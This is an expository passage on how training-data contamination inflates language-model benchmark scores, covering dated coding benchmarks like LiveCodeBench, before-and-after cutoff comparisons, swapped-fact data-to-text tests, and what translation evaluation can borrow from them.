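A programming benchmark gives the model a description of a problem, runs the model's program on a set of test inputs, and passes any program that returns the right outputs. A memorised program therefore scores no higher than a correct original one, whereas a memorised translation outscores an equally good paraphrase, as in the bridge example. Memorisation helps only with problems the model couldn't have solved otherwise, where it turns a fail into a pass. Running the program doesn't reveal whether the model memorised it.

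According to *You Don't Need Public Tests to Generate Correct Code* (2026), current models pass more than 90% of the problems in HumanEval and MBPP, two older coding benchmarks, but contamination makes those figures increasingly suspect. Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) built *LiveCodeBench* to avoid contamination. They collected problems from LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces, websites that hold regular programming contests, and recorded the date of each contest. The first 511 problems covered May 2023 to May 2024. Evaluators test a model only on problems published after its training cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. If the developer hasn't published a cutoff, they use the model's release date instead.

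The score, pass@1, is the share of a model's programs that pass every test. Jain and colleagues had each model write ten programs per problem and ran them on 17 tests on average. Codestral, a programming model from the French company Mistral, had these results:

| Problems from | Pass@1 |
|---|---|
| May 2023 to January 2024 | 36.5 |
| February 2024 onwards | 28.3 |

If the earlier and later problems were equally hard, 8.2 points of the earlier score would be inflation. A test with equal numbers of problems from each period would give a score of 32.4, which is 4.1 points too high.

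Greater difficulty in the later problems is unlikely to explain the largest drops, because GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro and the Claude 3 models showed no drastic change over the same months. The most extreme drop was in DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter base model, which solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 and almost none from September, the month DeepSeek released its models. These figures are rough because there were fewer than 20 LeetCode problems a month. Scores on AtCoder problems were fairly steady, which suggests that the models had trained on material from LeetCode but not from AtCoder.

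Jain and colleagues also saw the drop in a related DeepSeek model when they changed the task, for example by asking it to repair a faulty program or predict a program's output. In Wei and colleagues' WinoGrande test, by contrast, memorised items stopped helping once the format changed. A model that has read several solutions and discussions of a problem may have learned more than a single answer to it.

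### Measuring the jump at the cutoff

To allow for changes in difficulty, Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, compare the model with others, as Enis and Hopkins did for translation. They use LiveCodeBench, which by then had 1,055 problems. For a chosen date, they calculate:

jump = (model − comparison models, before the date) − (model − comparison models, after the date)

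Their comparison models have cutoffs in 2025, so they may have trained on the problems from both periods. That isn't a flaw, because their own contamination shouldn't change suddenly at another model's cutoff. If the tested model memorised problems, the jump should appear at its own cutoff and nowhere else. In percentage points of pass@1, the results were:

| Model | Own cutoff | Jump at its own cutoff | Jumps at five other dates |
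|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 9.0 | −5.6 to −0.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | 9.5 | −1.9 to 12.8 |

Only the two jumps at the models' own cutoffs were statistically significant, which is good evidence of contamination in both models. Claude's 12.8 was very imprecise because the set contained few problems from after that date.

Tests made of dated problems are still in use, but a strict date limit leaves few problems. *USA* (2026), a study of how to train language agents, tested models on a recent window of LiveCodeBench. It dropped 12 problems because their official solutions failed the tests supplied with them, which left 58. Each problem is therefore worth 1.7 percentage points, so some differences between models that look large will be due to chance.

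*You Don't Need Public Tests to Generate Correct Code* also names LiveCodeBench Pro, SWE-bench-Live and LiveBench as tests that use only problems newer than a model's training cutoff, and reports that leading models do much worse on them than on older tests. Contamination doesn't explain the whole drop, because the newer tests are also harder than HumanEval, which consists of small, isolated problems. A small DeepSeek model passed 59.8% of an extended HumanEval and 26.3% of LiveCodeBench's easy problems, but the two sets differ in more than age.

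### Drops without contamination

Researchers have also used before-and-after comparisons outside programming. In *Task Contamination*, Li and Flanigan (2024) compared 12 models on 16 classification datasets, for tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. On datasets released before a model's training data was collected, the model was more likely to beat a baseline that always gives the most common answer. To check whether newer datasets were just harder, they looked at the accuracy of ordinary models trained on each dataset and found no relation to its release date. Even so, they describe the method as good at catching contamination but prone to false alarms.

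They also looked for word-for-word recall on Spider, a test in which the model turns a question into a database query. Models that reproduced more of the official queries exactly were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.88. They call this strong evidence of contamination, but there are often only one or two natural ways to write a short query, so a better model would produce more exact matches even if it had never seen the official queries.

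Zhang and Stadie show that comparing scores on earlier and later questions can easily mislead. They tested five leading models on questions about future events, using only questions whose outcomes came after each model's cutoff, so no model could have read the answers. Yet four of the five did significantly better on the earlier half of their questions, which an evaluator would normally read as a sign of contamination. The likely reason is that a model knows more about the world close to its cutoff than about the months that follow. Zhang and Stadie also prove that scores alone can't separate this effect from memorisation. A model may also have memorised answers without showing a drop, since other changes can offset the effect of memorisation.

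To test their method, they trained two copies of a Qwen model on the same 95 million tokens, including news-style documents about the questions. One copy's documents gave the outcomes, and the other's left them out. Only the first copy showed a clear jump at the artificial cutoff, but the jump was about twice the true average inflation. Most of the outcomes were "no", so the first copy had also learned to lean towards "no", which lowered its scores on later questions and widened the gap.

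Contest problems depend much less on current events than forecasts do, so changing difficulty is probably the bigger concern for LiveCodeBench. It is probably the bigger concern for translation too, although recent news contains names and events that are not in a model's training data.

### Text from tables and facts

In data-to-text generation, a model turns structured data into prose. For example, it might be given Nie Haisheng's date of birth (13 October 1964) and occupation (fighter pilot) and have to write a sentence or two stating them. The closest parallel to translation into English is WikiBio, where the input is a Wikipedia fact box and the expected answer is a sentence already published on the same page. If a developer's software keeps only the page's running text, the model trains on the answer without the input, as it does with the pages behind FLORES.

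One way to avoid this is to keep using Wikipedia but take only new tables. *FreshTab* (Onderková, Plátek and colleagues, 2025) collects recent tables on demand in English, German, French and Russian. Models' descriptions of the recent tables scored clearly worse on automatic metrics, but neither human nor language-model judges confirmed the difference. Anyone relying on the automatic scores alone could have taken the drop as a sign of contamination, and translation evaluators who compare BLEU on an old test and a new one run the same risk.

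*Beyond Traditional Benchmarks* (Kasner and Dušek, 2024) evaluates models without reference texts. Its tool, Quintd, requests new data from public online services. A poster by Dušek and Kasner (2024) lists five kinds of data, including weather forecasts, phone specifications and sports results, with 100 test items each. People and GPT-4 compared the models' texts with the data and marked every error. More than 80% of the texts by three small open models contained at least one error. A phone's description may well be on the web already, but a model that repeats it is still marked wrong wherever the description disagrees with the data.

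*Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026) follows the same approach with newer models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, as judges. The paper also checks how much of the data each text covers, because a model can avoid errors by writing less. A translation can't be shortened as freely, but a judge that looks only for wrong statements could miss omissions there too.

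### Changing the facts

Structured data is easy to alter so that the correct output appears on no web page. *The 2024 GEM Shared Task on Multilingual Data-to-Text Generation* (Sedoc, Mille and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Barack Obama's birth year, 1961. A program can replace Obama with another real person, so that the input gives 1961 as Lady Gaga's birth year, or with an invented person, Wonyer Lator, born in 4397.

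In the 2024 competition, Mille and colleagues used WebNLG, which they treated as already exposed because all of it had been online for more than three years, and a new set of facts about people from Wikidata, a public database. They commissioned new reference texts for both. These are BLEU scores for four of the seven systems:

| System | WebNLG, true | WebNLG, swapped | Wikidata, true | Wikidata, swapped |
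|---|---|---|---|---|
| DipInfo-UniTo (language model) | 32.3 | 29.0 | 27.2 | 32.0 |
| DCU-NLG-PBN (language model) | 29.1 | 25.2 | 24.0 | 30.3 |
| SaarLST (language models) | 29.7 | 23.5 | 28.3 | 26.5 |
| RDFpyrealb (hand-written rules) | 26.4 | 21.7 | 20.0 | 25.1 |

On WebNLG, every system did worse with swapped facts, as you would expect from contamination. But RDFpyrealb, a rule-based system with no memory of WebNLG's texts, lost 4.7 points, slightly more than the average for the other six. The swapped items, or their references, must have been harder to match. On Wikidata, all but one system did better with swapped facts. Mille and colleagues couldn't explain this, but the rule-based system also gained 5 points, so the items or references are probably the cause again.

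Human ratings also showed little sign that WebNLG inflated the systems' scores. Sedoc and colleagues report that SaarLST's average rating for including all the facts was 5.75 out of 7 on the WebNLG items and 6.03 on the Wikidata ones. DipInfo-UniTo also scored higher on Wikidata, while the other systems scored slightly lower or about the same.

A model might do worse on altered facts because they contradict what it learned in training. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* by giving nine models true, swapped and invented facts about Czech and Slovak topics. On a scale from 1 to 5, faithfulness to the input was only 0.05 points lower for swapped facts than for true ones. With a different language model as the judge, the gap was 0.18 points, but that judge's scores matched human ratings much less closely.

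There were a few exceptions. For example, when the input dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, Llama 4 Scout wrote the true year, 1620. An error like this shows that the model is relying on memory, as does an original name that reappears in the translation of an altered FLORES sentence. But the date may come from general knowledge rather than from the benchmark.

*Beyond Known Facts* (2026) tests how well models extract facts from text, using facts set in the future. A forecasting program generates the facts, and a language model then writes a description of each, which is the reverse of the task being tested. Neither the facts nor the descriptions existed before, so any contamination can only come from later copies of the test.

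### What translation can borrow

Dated tests work best when new items are regularly published with answers. Programming contests provide both, because the organisers write the problems and often the test cases too. News sites provide new text but no translations, so WMT has to commission references or pay judges every year.

When a benchmark input is altered, the reference answer has to change with it. A program can do this for a birth year, and Chen and colleagues did it for names in FLORES. Summaries are harder because a changed fact may affect the whole article. Any real change to a programming problem requires new test cases, since the old ones would reject a correct program.

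A translation can't be checked by running it, as a program can, but translation benchmarks can borrow a simpler method from the GEM competition, writing new references for old inputs. Against the new WebNLG references, RDFpyrealb's BLEU score hardly changed, while DCU-NLG-PBN's fell from 32.5 to 29.1. Other systems' scores rose, so the result doesn't prove memorisation, but it shows how much a ranking can depend on the wording of one set of references.

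For a test into English, someone who hasn't seen the original English could write new references by translating the German side of FLORES. If the new reference for the bridge sentence were "The bridge stayed shut for two days after the storm", a model that reproduced the original English word for word would score 47 BLEU instead of 100.
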